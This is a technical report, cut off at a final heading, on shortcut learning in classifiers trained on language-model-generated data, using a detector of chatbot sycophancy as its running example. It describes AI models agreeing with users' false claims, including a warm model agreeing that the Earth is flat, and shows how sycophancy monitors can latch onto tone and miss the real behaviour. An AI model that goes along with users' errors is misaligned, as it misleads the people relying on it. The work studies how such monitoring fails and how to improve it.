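# Shortcut learning in text classifiers trained on synthetic data, and how borderline negatives expose it

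## What a shortcut is when a language model writes both classes

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a label. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and companies that run chatbots use them to monitor what their chatbots write. To train a classifier, a developer gathers texts that have some property (positives) and texts that lack it (negatives), and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels. Developers used to collect and read real texts for this, but many now ask a large language model to write the texts, often both classes at once.

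When a language model writes both classes, they tend to differ in more ways than the developer asked for. If the positives are also friendlier than the negatives, a classifier can learn to detect friendliness instead of the intended property, and it will still score very well on any test drawn from the same source. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Such a classifier wrongly flags texts that lack the property but resemble the positives.

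### Why developers generate examples, and how

Some properties are so rare in real text that a developer could read for weeks and find only a handful of positives. In *SYNAPSE-G*, Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a language model write positives, then use them to find similar real texts in a large unlabelled collection. In medicine, privacy is a further obstacle. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), a systematic review, lists it alongside the rarity of some diseases and the time expert annotation takes. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes a system trained on invented clinical notes to avoid exposing it to patients' records. The paper acknowledges that such notes may differ from real ones and are no substitute for validation on real documentation.

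Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), motivated by cost, used a simple procedure to generate film reviews as training data in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They first told GPT-3.5-Turbo to imagine that it was a reviewer on IMDB, then asked it for a positive or negative review within a word limit. They collected 3,000 texts for each label and trained classifiers on them. In a variant, they also showed the model a few real examples before each request.

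The label enters the text through the wording of a prompt. The developer changes one word, "positive" to "negative", and the generator (the language model together with its prompts) changes whatever it associates with that word. Some of the change is in the target property, which is what the classifier is supposed to detect. The rest is in cues, which are other features, such as length, formality or a recurring phrase, that occur with the target property in the training data. A regularity of this sort, which predicts the label only because of how the dataset was made, is an artefact.

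### A detector of sycophantic replies

The example here is a detector of sycophancy in chatbots. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word for behaviours as different as agreeing with a false claim and praising the user too much. The largest group, 44 papers, was about models that side with a user's error against a correct answer. This detector has a similarly narrow target. A reply counts as sycophantic if it goes along with a user's false claim, and honest if it does not.

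In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built such detectors by training probes for sycophancy. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The main alternative, a fine-tuned classifier, is a language model whose own weights are trained to output the label. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports 98.3% accuracy for similar linear probes.

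If a developer asks a generator for sycophantic replies to mistaken users, and then for honest ones, the sycophantic replies will probably be warm and the honest ones cool. Ye and colleagues note that dictionary definitions of sycophancy centre on insincere praise, so using the word in a prompt already encourages a flattering tone. Warmth and sycophancy are also linked in the behaviour of language models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to be warmer, with more empathy, informal wording and validation. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In one example, a dejected user thinks that the Earth is flat. The warm model commiserates and agrees, while the original says that the Earth is a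 sphere. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a rating instrument over four studies, also links perceived sycophancy with perceived empathy.

But the association is loose. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, the original models' error rates ran from 4% to 35% across tasks, and warmth training added about 7 percentage points on average when the question came with no extra context, so most warm replies to those questions were still correct. Sycophancy can also persist when there is less flattery. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three modes of sycophancy, and a language model judge gave all three nearly the same score for capitulation (0.93 to 0.95 out of 1), while their flattery scores ran from 0.52 to 0.82. Tone and content can vary separately, and combining them gives four kinds of reply. The invented examples below answer a user who has said that Sydney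 is the capital of Australia.

| | Warm | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| **Sycophantic** | "You clearly know your geography! Yes, it's Sydney." | "Correct. The capital is Sydney." |
| **Honest** | "So many people think that, and I can see why! It's actually Canberra." | "No. The capital is Canberra." |

Most such generated data falls into two of these cells, warm-sycophantic and cool-honest. A warm honest reply is a borderline negative because it lacks the target property but shares the positives' style. A cool sycophantic reply is a borderline positive because it has the property without the usual cues.

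Both neglected cells, warm honesty and cool sycophancy, matter in practice. A warm honest reply is a clear negative under the narrow definition, and the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed would mostly not object. The 106 respondents rated behaviours that convey deference or comfort only through tone and omission at 0.14 on a scale from −3 to +3, close to neutral. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested cool sycophancy in an experiment where 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The experiment separately varied whether the chatbot paid compliments and whether it shifted its stance towards the participant's. Shifting stance raised trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral and lowered it when the chatbot was complimentary. The chatbot was agreeing with opinions rather than false claims, so the result applies only loosely here, but it suggests that a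 detector of warmth would miss the agreement that users are most inclined to believe.

### What the scores look like

In an invented example, the generator makes 95% of its positives and 5% of its negatives warm. The developer holds back 1,000 of each for an in-distribution test, which uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data. The classifier has learned only warmth, so it flags every warm reply and passes every cool one. In real use, 10% of replies are sycophantic, 95% of those are still warm, and 40% of honest replies are warm too.

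| | Generated test set (2,000 replies) | Real use (1,000 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, sycophantic (flagged) | 950 | 95 |
| Cool, sycophantic (missed) | 50 | 5 |
| Warm, honest (flagged) | 50 | 360 |
| Cool, honest (passed) | 950 | 540 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 63.5% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 40% |
| Precision | 95% | 21% |

Accuracy is the share of all replies that receive the right label. Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are actually positive. The classifier is the same in both columns and flags every warm honest reply in each. The test set contains only 50 of these replies among 1,000 negatives. In real use they make up 360 of 900 negatives, and roughly four in five flags are false alarms.

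The invented rate of 10% is not unrealistic. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that give its Claude models a sycophancy rate of 9% in conversations where the user doesn't push back and 18% in those where the user does, although Anthropic may count a different set of behaviours. Accuracy is a poor measure when positives are this rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

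Most classifiers return a score, and the developer chooses a decision threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold usually lowers the false-positive rate but also loses some recall. It does not help much here. If the score measures only warmth, a higher threshold stops flagging honest replies and equally warm sycophantic ones together, and the cool sycophantic replies still have the lowest scores. Bajwa and Poesio prefer a measure that needs no threshold, the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. For the warmth classifier, counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.95 on the generated test but about 0.78 in real use, so the generated test's AUROC is as misleading as its accuracy.

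A careful developer could find the problem in the generated test set by sorting the errors by tone, since all 50 false positives are warm and honest. But they would first have to suspect tone, and a 5% error rate gives little reason to, because a few ambiguous replies could produce the same rate. A more consistent generator would make the problem harder to find. If every positive were warm and every negative cool, the warmth classifier would score 100%, as would a perfect detector of sycophancy.

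The sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used include negatives that can expose a shortcut based on agreement. In 29% of the negatives, the user states a true belief and the reply honestly agrees, so it looks just like a sycophantic reply. A probe that had learned only "the reply agrees" would flag all of these, giving it a false-positive rate of 29% and, on a balanced test set, an accuracy of 85.5%, which is low enough to notice. These negatives would not protect against a shortcut based on warmth, because the published example replies are bare statements of the form "I believe the city is in Germany", with hardly any tone to learn. A stress test evaluates a classifier on cases chosen to separate the target property from a suspected cue, and it bears only on the cue that its builder had in mind.

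### The general definition

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. The intended rule succeeds in both settings. A rule that only memorises the training examples differs from a shortcut because it fails even on new examples from the same source.

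Geirhos and colleagues' simplest demonstration is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it does no better than guessing once the shapes move, because it learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all have worked on the original pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on similar data can distinguish these rules. The sycophancy grid has the same structure, with warmth in place of location.

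The same pattern appears in medical images and in text. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. For text, *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) discusses FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, where claims with a negation such as "not" mostly carry the label "refutes". The paper formally defines a set of words in a text as a shortcut if the classifier gives those words alone the same label as the whole text, that label is wrong, and the set makes up no more than half of the text.

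This definition is precise but too narrow here. Warmth can be spread over a whole reply, and a rule based only on warmth is a shortcut even on replies it classifies correctly. In this report, a shortcut is a classifier's reliance on a cue in place of the target property, whether or not the answer is correct. Why training would favor the cue when both are available is a theoretical question.

### Wrong labels, missing variety and cues

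Generated data can have other faults, and developers often fail to distinguish them. One is mislabelling. A developer asks for a sycophantic reply, the generator politely corrects the user instead, and the reply is still labelled positive. If such errors are random, they blur the boundary between the classes without steering the classifier towards warmth over any other feature.

Generated text can also be monotonous. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that generated texts drift towards typical patterns and lose the variance of natural ones. Li and colleagues tried to counter this by repeatedly prompting for "something more diverse" than the previous texts. Monotony alone does not create a shortcut. If every reply in the training set were warm, whether honest or sycophantic, the set would badly lack variety, but warmth would not help a classifier tell the two classes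 apart.

A cue misleads a classifier when it is more common in one class than the other. The empty cells of the grid are a lack of variety in one sense, but a developer can have thousands of topics and flawless labels and still leave them empty. Tavakkol and colleagues analyse the quality of synthetic data in terms of validity and diversity, and a dataset could do well on both, as usually measured, even if tone predicted the label. Generating ten times as many replies from the same two prompts would not help, because the split would still be 95 to 5. Cleaning the labels might even strengthen the cue, if a human or model checker threw out cool sycophantic replies as not sycophantic enough.

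*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a project that treated the problems separately. Its developers had GPT-4 write 33,100 documents, checked each against their categories and removed duplicates of the real data. They then generated 6,400 more documents for the difficult cases, including 3,000 dangerous documents that looked safe and 2,500 safe ones that looked dangerous. These two groups match the neglected cells of the grid. The paper calls all 6,400 "hard negatives", but that term is better kept for borderline negatives used in training, which here are the 2,500 safe documents that looked dangerous.

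## Theory: why a classifier follows the style instead of the property

The generator changes whatever it associates with the class name in the prompt, so P(cue | positive) and P(cue | negative) will differ for almost any cue. For cues such as warmth, length and exclamation marks, the two probabilities would match only if the generator didn't associate those cues with "sycophantic", and nothing in the procedure ensures that.

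A classifier works in the other direction, from the text to the label. When the two classes are the same size,

P(positive | cue) = P(cue | positive) / (P(cue | positive) + P(cue | negative)).

If 95% of the sycophantic replies and 5% of the honest ones are warm, as before, this comes to 95%. Much weaker cues also carry some information. If the phrase "good question" appears in 11% of the sycophantic replies and 9% of the honest ones, then 55% of the replies containing it are sycophantic, compared with 50% of all replies.

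### A test for small imbalances

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, developed a statistical test for such imbalances in datasets that people wrote or collected. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, helps predict the label on its own. They then model a biased writer who thinks of an example and, if it has a certain feature and a negative label, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. In the resulting dataset, the share of positives among examples with the feature is 1/(2 − r), which is 0.5 when r is 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1.

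Gardner and colleagues had human writers in mind, and they don't claim that anyone literally works this way. But the formula also applies to a generator. If a cue is less common among negatives than among positives by a fraction r, the formula for P(positive | cue) above also reduces to 1/(2 − r). For "good question", r is about 0.18.

The test compares the observed share of positives among texts with the feature, p̂, with the base rate, p₀:

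z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the feature, and z measures how far p̂ lies from the base rate, relative to the variation expected by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 to limit false positives. This puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The table applies this test to "good question" in datasets of three sizes.

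| Texts in the dataset | Texts with the phrase | Expected z | Share of positives needed to reach z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 52.5% |

The generator's bias is the same in every row because n does not appear in 1/(2 − r). Generating more text only reduces the noise around the bias, which makes it easier both to detect and to learn. In 1,000 texts, the phrase appears about 55 times among positives and 45 times among negatives, and chance reverses that order about one time in seven. In 100,000 texts, the counts are about 5,500 and 4,500, so a reversal is practically impossible and a classifier can learn the association reliably.

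There is some evidence that trained models learn small imbalances. Gardner and colleagues fed models single words and compared the effects of high-z and low-z words. On SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, high-z words raised the probability of their associated class by 8 to 15 percentage points more than low-z words did. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think dataset size is the likely reason. They may well be right, but they also used a different model for each dataset, and a single word is an unusual input.

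Their analysis of multiple writers is also relevant to generated data. If writers have different biases, these tend to cancel as the number of writers grows, but biases induced by shared instructions do not. A single generator with a fixed pair of prompts is like one writer writing the whole dataset. Adding a second language model would reduce the effect of the first model's quirks, but probably not the effect of an association between sycophancy and flattery that both models learned from ordinary usage.

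A high z in this test shows that a feature correlates with the label, but the developer still has to judge whether the feature is an artefact. Gardner and colleagues treat every single-feature correlation as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive film review, because a sarcastic reviewer can use the word too. That standard is defensible for measuring language understanding but too strict for a developer who wants a useful filter. In the sycophancy data, "you're right" would get a high z, and to some extent it should, because agreement is part of the target property.

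### Two rules with the same training loss

An imbalance in the data lets a classifier use a cue, but it does not explain why training would favour the cue over the property, which predicts the label at least as well.

In the extreme case, every positive in the training data is warm and every negative is cool. Warmth is coded as +1 for warm and −1 for cool, and sycophancy as +1 for sycophantic and −1 for honest. The classifier's score is u × warmth + v × sycophancy, and it flags any reply with a positive score. The two inputs are always equal in the training data, so every positive scores u + v and every negative scores −(u + v). The training loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels, therefore depends only on u + v. A classifier that uses only warmth (u = 1, v = 0) has the same loss as one that uses only sycophancy (u = 0, v = 1). But a warm, honest reply scores u − v, so the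 warmth classifier wrongly flags it and the sycophancy classifier does not.

The division between u and v must then depend on the initial weights, how training changes them, and any penalty on large weights, rather than on the loss.

### Simplicity bias, predictivity and availability

Training tends to favour the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which networks relied only on the simplest feature, even though every feature predicted the label perfectly. Randomising all the complex features left the AUROC at 1.00, while randomising only the simple feature reduced it to about 0.5, which is chance.

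"Simple" is hard to define, though. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. The clearest evidence therefore comes from experiments in which the researchers built the features themselves.

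*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The second half contained a hard feature, which required a nonlinear computation and matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard one. In a separate experiment on images, where two features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks represented colour better than shape and shape better than texture. A linear decoder also recovered colour best and texture worst from untrained networks.

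A feature's influence depends on at least two quantities. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call them predictivity, how reliably the feature indicates the training label, and availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated datasets with two hidden features and varied each quantity separately. One way they made a feature more available was to amplify it, so that it accounted for more of the variation in the input. When they amplified the less predictive feature enough, networks relied on it, and this effect grew with network depth. The effect also appeared in images where the two features were the colours of two shapes. There, a feature became more available when its shape covered more pixels.

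Warmth has a large footprint in text because it can affect every sentence of a reply, whereas going along with a false claim may take a single "yes". In the running example, warmth matches the label 95% of the time and sycophancy always does, assuming the labels are correct. A classifier should therefore learn sycophancy if only predictivity matters, but it could easily learn warmth if availability matters too.

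### Why a few counterexamples may not be enough

Several theoretical results suggest that the 5% of training replies in which tone and label disagree can have little effect on what the classifier learns, even though they are evidence against the warmth rule.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. Identifying sycophancy is loosely similar, because it requires knowing both what the user claimed and what the reply affirmed. A third input, the cue, matches the label by itself in all but a small share of cases.

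In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast, which then slows down everything else. Under the loss function they use, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An example that the network gets right with 99% confidence has a fiftieth of the influence of one at 50%. Once the cue has made the network confident about most examples, those examples contribute little towards learning the property. They prove that accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the cue and to 0% on those that contradict it, even when there is about enough data to learn the property if the cue were absent.

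The proof requires the share of contradicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, such as 5%, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the property as well, without forgetting the cue.

A rival explanation, from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), is that standard training tends to find the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. A feature with larger values produces a wide margin with smaller weights. The paper studies a linear task that contains a perfectly reliable feature and an unreliable shortcut with larger values. Standard training still produces a model that uses the shortcut where it works and overfits to the remaining examples. The final training loss is around 10⁻⁹, so incomplete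 training cannot be the reason.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that margins cannot be the whole explanation, because in their linear networks the shortcut can dominate even under methods that control the margin. Their account depends on the size of each cluster of similar examples and the spread within it. Suppose the two filled cells of the grid each hold 47.5% of the replies and the two neglected cells each hold 2.5%, and the four clusters lie at distance 1 from the origin in unrelated directions. With a spread of 1 within each cluster, their formula gives the direction of a filled cell about 13 times the weight of a neglected one. With almost no spread, the weights are nearly equal. Real replies vary widely within each cell, so the first case is probably more realistic.

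### The linear case

We can work out which feature dominates a linear probe with basic vector algebra. Every reply produces a vector of activations in the language model. Let a be the average change in that vector when a reply goes from cool to warm with its content unchanged, and b the average change when it goes from honest to sycophantic with its tone unchanged. If the two changes add up, the average warm sycophantic reply is at (a + b)/2 relative to the midpoint of the grid, and the average cool honest reply is at −(a + b)/2.

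A probe assigns one weight to each activation, and its weights also form a vector. The simplest probe takes the difference between the average positive and the average negative, which here is a + b. A reply's score is the dot product of this vector with the reply's position relative to the midpoint, and the probe flags positive scores. For the average warm honest reply, which lies at (a − b)/2, the score is

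(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − a·b + b·a − |b|²)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2.

The cross terms cancel, so the result does not depend on the angle between a and b. A cool sycophantic reply gets the same score with the opposite sign. If the shift from warmth is longer than the shift from sycophancy, the probe flags the average warm honest reply and passes the average cool sycophantic one. The table shows the scores when a has length 3, b has length 1, and the two are at right angles.

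| Reply | Position relative to the midpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, sycophantic | (a + b)/2 | +5 |
| Warm, honest | (a − b)/2 | +4 |
| Cool, sycophantic | (b − a)/2 | −4 |
| Cool, honest | −(a + b)/2 | −5 |

The probe scores a warm, honest reply almost as high for sycophancy as a real positive. Each shift counts in proportion to the square of its length, so a shift three times as long counts nine times as much.

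Suppose individual replies scatter normally around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe along a + b then gets 94% of in-distribution test replies right, but it flags 90% of warm honest replies and misses 90% of cool sycophantic ones. A probe along b alone would get only 69% right on the same test, so a developer who chose by test score would choose the worse detector. With a standard deviation of 0.1, both probes would be nearly perfect on that test, but the one along a + b would still flag nearly every warm honest reply.

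Placing a small share of the examples in the conflict cells is not enough to correct the probe. If 95% of positives and 5% of negatives are warm, the difference between the class averages is 0.9a + b, and the average warm honest reply still scores about +3.6. For this simple probe, that score falls to zero only when about 56% of positives and 44% of negatives are warm.

The same algebra shows that a probe can score highly without detecting the property. If b is zero, the activations contain no trace of sycophancy, but the probe points along a and still separates the training classes. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with activations that did not contain the concept. Probe accuracy was about 50% when the concept was unrelated to another feature that the activations did contain, and it rose as the correlation grew. *Probing the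 Probes* (2025) also reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

### Where the derivation fails

The derivation assumes that the effects of tone and content are additive. They may not be, since flattery combined with agreement could activate something in the model that neither activates alone. Such an interaction moves the scores of both conflict cells in the same direction, so the probe might flag both or pass both. The difference between the two scores is still |a|² − |b|², provided that a and b are averages over the whole grid.

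It also assumes that the probe points along a + b. This is true for a probe based on class averages, and approximately true for logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. With a weak penalty, it holds only if the activations scatter about equally in all directions. Otherwise the probe gives less weight to directions with more scatter, and each length has to be divided by the standard deviation along its direction. If the standard deviation were 4 along a and 1 along b, the comparison would be between (3/4)² and 1², and the property would have the larger effect.

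Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased towards available features, but this doesn't contradict the derivation above, because their datasets differ from its setup. In their datasets, amplifying a feature also amplifies its scatter, so a linear model can undo the change by shrinking the weight. In the derivation, the scatter stays the same, so a longer shift makes the cue more predictive as well as more available. For networks that use the ReLU, a common nonlinearity, Hermann and colleagues prove a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features, and its direction again depends on the difference between two squared shifts. The proof relies on approximations, including very small scatter, and shows the direction of the bias but not that it is large.

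The theory fails most seriously for fine-tuned classifiers. A probe uses the activations as they are, but fine-tuning changes them, so a and b can grow or shrink during training. A fine-tuned model could also learn to rely on one telltale word that barely affects the average activation over a whole reply. For both reasons, the lengths of a and b measured before training are at best a rough guide to what a fine-tuned classifier will learn.

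Pretraining still matters for such models. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports experiments that fine-tuned a pretrained language model on sentences supporting a surface rule and a grammatical rule equally well. It concludes that pretraining can teach a model to favour the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites an earlier finding that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model: how easily it can be extracted after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. These factors closely resemble availability and predictivity, but they can't be reduced to a comparison of two lengths.

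### What no in-distribution test can reveal

Even without these assumptions, no in-distribution test can tell the warmth rule apart from the sycophancy rule when the conflict cells are empty, just as no test on similar pictures could tell location apart from shape in the stars and moons example. If only one generated reply in 1,000 falls in a conflict cell, the warmth rule still scores 99.9%, and a developer needs about 3,000 test replies for a 95% chance of seeing a case where the rules disagree.

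To predict which cue will dominate in a given dataset, the linear formula needs the lengths of the shifts, which controlled experiments can estimate. Generated classes usually differ in several cues at once. Suppose that sycophantic replies are also longer than honest ones, and that reply length shifts the activations by 2, at right angles to the other two shifts. The probe then flags an honest reply that is warm but short, which scores (9 − 4 − 1)/2 = +2, but passes one that is cool but long, which scores (−9 + 4 − 1)/2 = −3. A developer who suspected only reply length, and tested the probe on long, cool, honest replies, would find nothing wrong.

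## Audits of generated datasets

A developer can search a dataset for cues without suspecting any particular one in advance. The usual method is to train a simple classifier on an input that should not be enough to determine the label. If the task is to compare two texts, the developer hides one of them, and the resulting classifier is called a partial-input baseline. If the task involves a single text, the developer can reduce it to word counts, which omit word order. The developer then compares the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples with that of always guessing the most common label. If the classifier is clearly more accurate, the visible part of the input predicts the label by itself.

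For the sycophancy detector, the auditor could hide the user's message and train a word-count classifier on the replies alone. Without the user's claim or any facts about Australia, the classifier should learn little from "The capital is Sydney". But if tone matches the label 95% of the time, as before, the classifier could reach about 95% accuracy by using compliments and exclamation marks. If the finished detector scored 97% on the same test, the wording of the replies could explain nearly all of that score.

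### Text that people wrote

Researchers developed these audits on datasets written by paid online workers. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) examined a test of story understanding. Workers had read the first four sentences of a story and written two endings, one that made sense and one that didn't. The test asks a system to pick the ending that makes sense. Its designers had taken care to have the same person write both endings to a story, and nine baseline systems had scored roughly at chance.

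Schwartz and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the story endings alone. Its features were sentence length and short runs of characters and words. In the runs of words, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech to remove most of the topic. The model correctly labelled 64.5% of single endings as right or wrong. Given both endings to a story, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, only 2.3 percentage points below the best published system. Right endings had more exclamation marks, and wrong ones had more negative words such as "hates".

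They also compared the right endings with the ones the original writers had given their own stories. Both kinds made sense, yet a classifier could tell them apart 68.5% of the time. The difference between finishing one's own story and finishing a stranger's was enough to change the style. A generator that gets one prompt for positives and another for negatives is also doing two different tasks, so its style may differ between them too.

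SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from the previous section, also came from paid workers. They saw a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). These three sentences are called hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a word-count classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, where the most common label covers only 34% of the examples, and 52% to 54% on MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied sources.

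The cues suggest that workers saved effort by reusing easy contradictions and words from the instructions. Many wrote contradictions with "nobody" or "sleeping", since a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. The instructions included the example "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports similar cues in several inference datasets.

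### The same instructions, given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the SNLI procedure with language models in place of crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original instructions, with a small change to fix the output format, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. This gave them 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model. They also tried PaLM 2, but checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and dropped it because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

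They then fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 86% on Mistral's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. Naive Bayes, a much simpler method based only on which words occur, scored 80% to 92% on the generated sets and 64% on the human-written set.

GPT-4's data had the strongest artefacts, but also the most accurate labels. In the hand check, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of its labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. A developer who chose a dataset by label accuracy alone would therefore have picked the one whose labels a classifier can most easily predict from the hypothesis, without the premise.

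Much of the effect comes from give-away words, which Proebsting and Poliak define as those that occur with one label at least 80% of the time. In the training set GPT-4 wrote, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, and 92% of those hypotheses are contradictions. Since GPT-4 wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption, roughly a third of its contradictions mention swimming, mostly in the phrase "swimming in a pool". In the human-written set, the most frequent give-away for contradiction is "sleeping", which appears in only about 3% of contradictions. "Swimming" would get a z of about 159 in the test by Gardner and colleagues, where about 5 was enough for significance.

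Other giveaways came from the prompt. Llama 2 used "Someone" about 4,000 times, almost always in neutral hypotheses, and the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis contains that word. A Naive Bayes classifier with only ten words as features scored above 60% on every generated set, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

The artefacts also carried over from one generator to another. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the accuracy of BERT classifiers trained and tested without premises, for every combination of training and test set.

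| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier trained on human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human-written ones. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to share many of the workers' patterns, but more consistently. The scores across generators also fit Gardner and colleagues' argument that adding writers doesn't cancel biases from shared instructions. A developer who checked a detector on a second model's text could therefore be badly misled, at least if both models had the same prompt. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so it is hard to say how much of the overlap comes from the prompt and how much from patterns common to the models.

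Their procedure was also very simple. They didn't filter the output, and each model received one caption at a time, so it could not follow the advice given to workers against reusing the same sentence. This probably explains some of the repeated references to swimming. The models date from 2023, and a current model with varied prompts may well produce less repetition. The range of 86% to 96% is best read as a result for unfiltered text from one prompt, and a developer using a different procedure would need to run the audit again.

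### Questions that give away their answers

In *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024) found an artefact while investigating an odd result. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write training data for six tasks, with several kinds of prompt and 1,000 examples for each. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, they trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the generated questions and tested it on real ones. The most basic prompt, which only described the task, produced the most repetitive questions but the best classifier.

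The other prompts often produced questions such as "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?", where "only" suggests that the answer is no. Li, Bonatti and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa had learned to rely on such words instead of the passage. They counted the questions that contained "not", "significant", "only", "just", "few" or "little", then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase every question as something people would search for online. The table gives the counts and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

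| Prompt | Suspect questions, before | Suspect questions, after | F1, before | F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and a topic | 230 | 208 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Task and one example | 131 | 74 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Task and three examples | 90 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Task and five examples | 57 | 28 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Before rephrasing, the prompts that produced more suspect questions mostly led to worse classifiers, which supports the explanation, but the effect of rephrasing does not support it. With the topic prompt, the number of suspect questions hardly fell, but F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.77. With three or five examples, the number fell by half or more and F1 got slightly worse. Rephrasing must have changed something besides those six words. It may have removed other hints or made the questions more like the real ones. A classifier trained on the questions alone would have been a better measure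 because it does not depend on a list of words chosen after reading the data.

### Traces in the trained classifier

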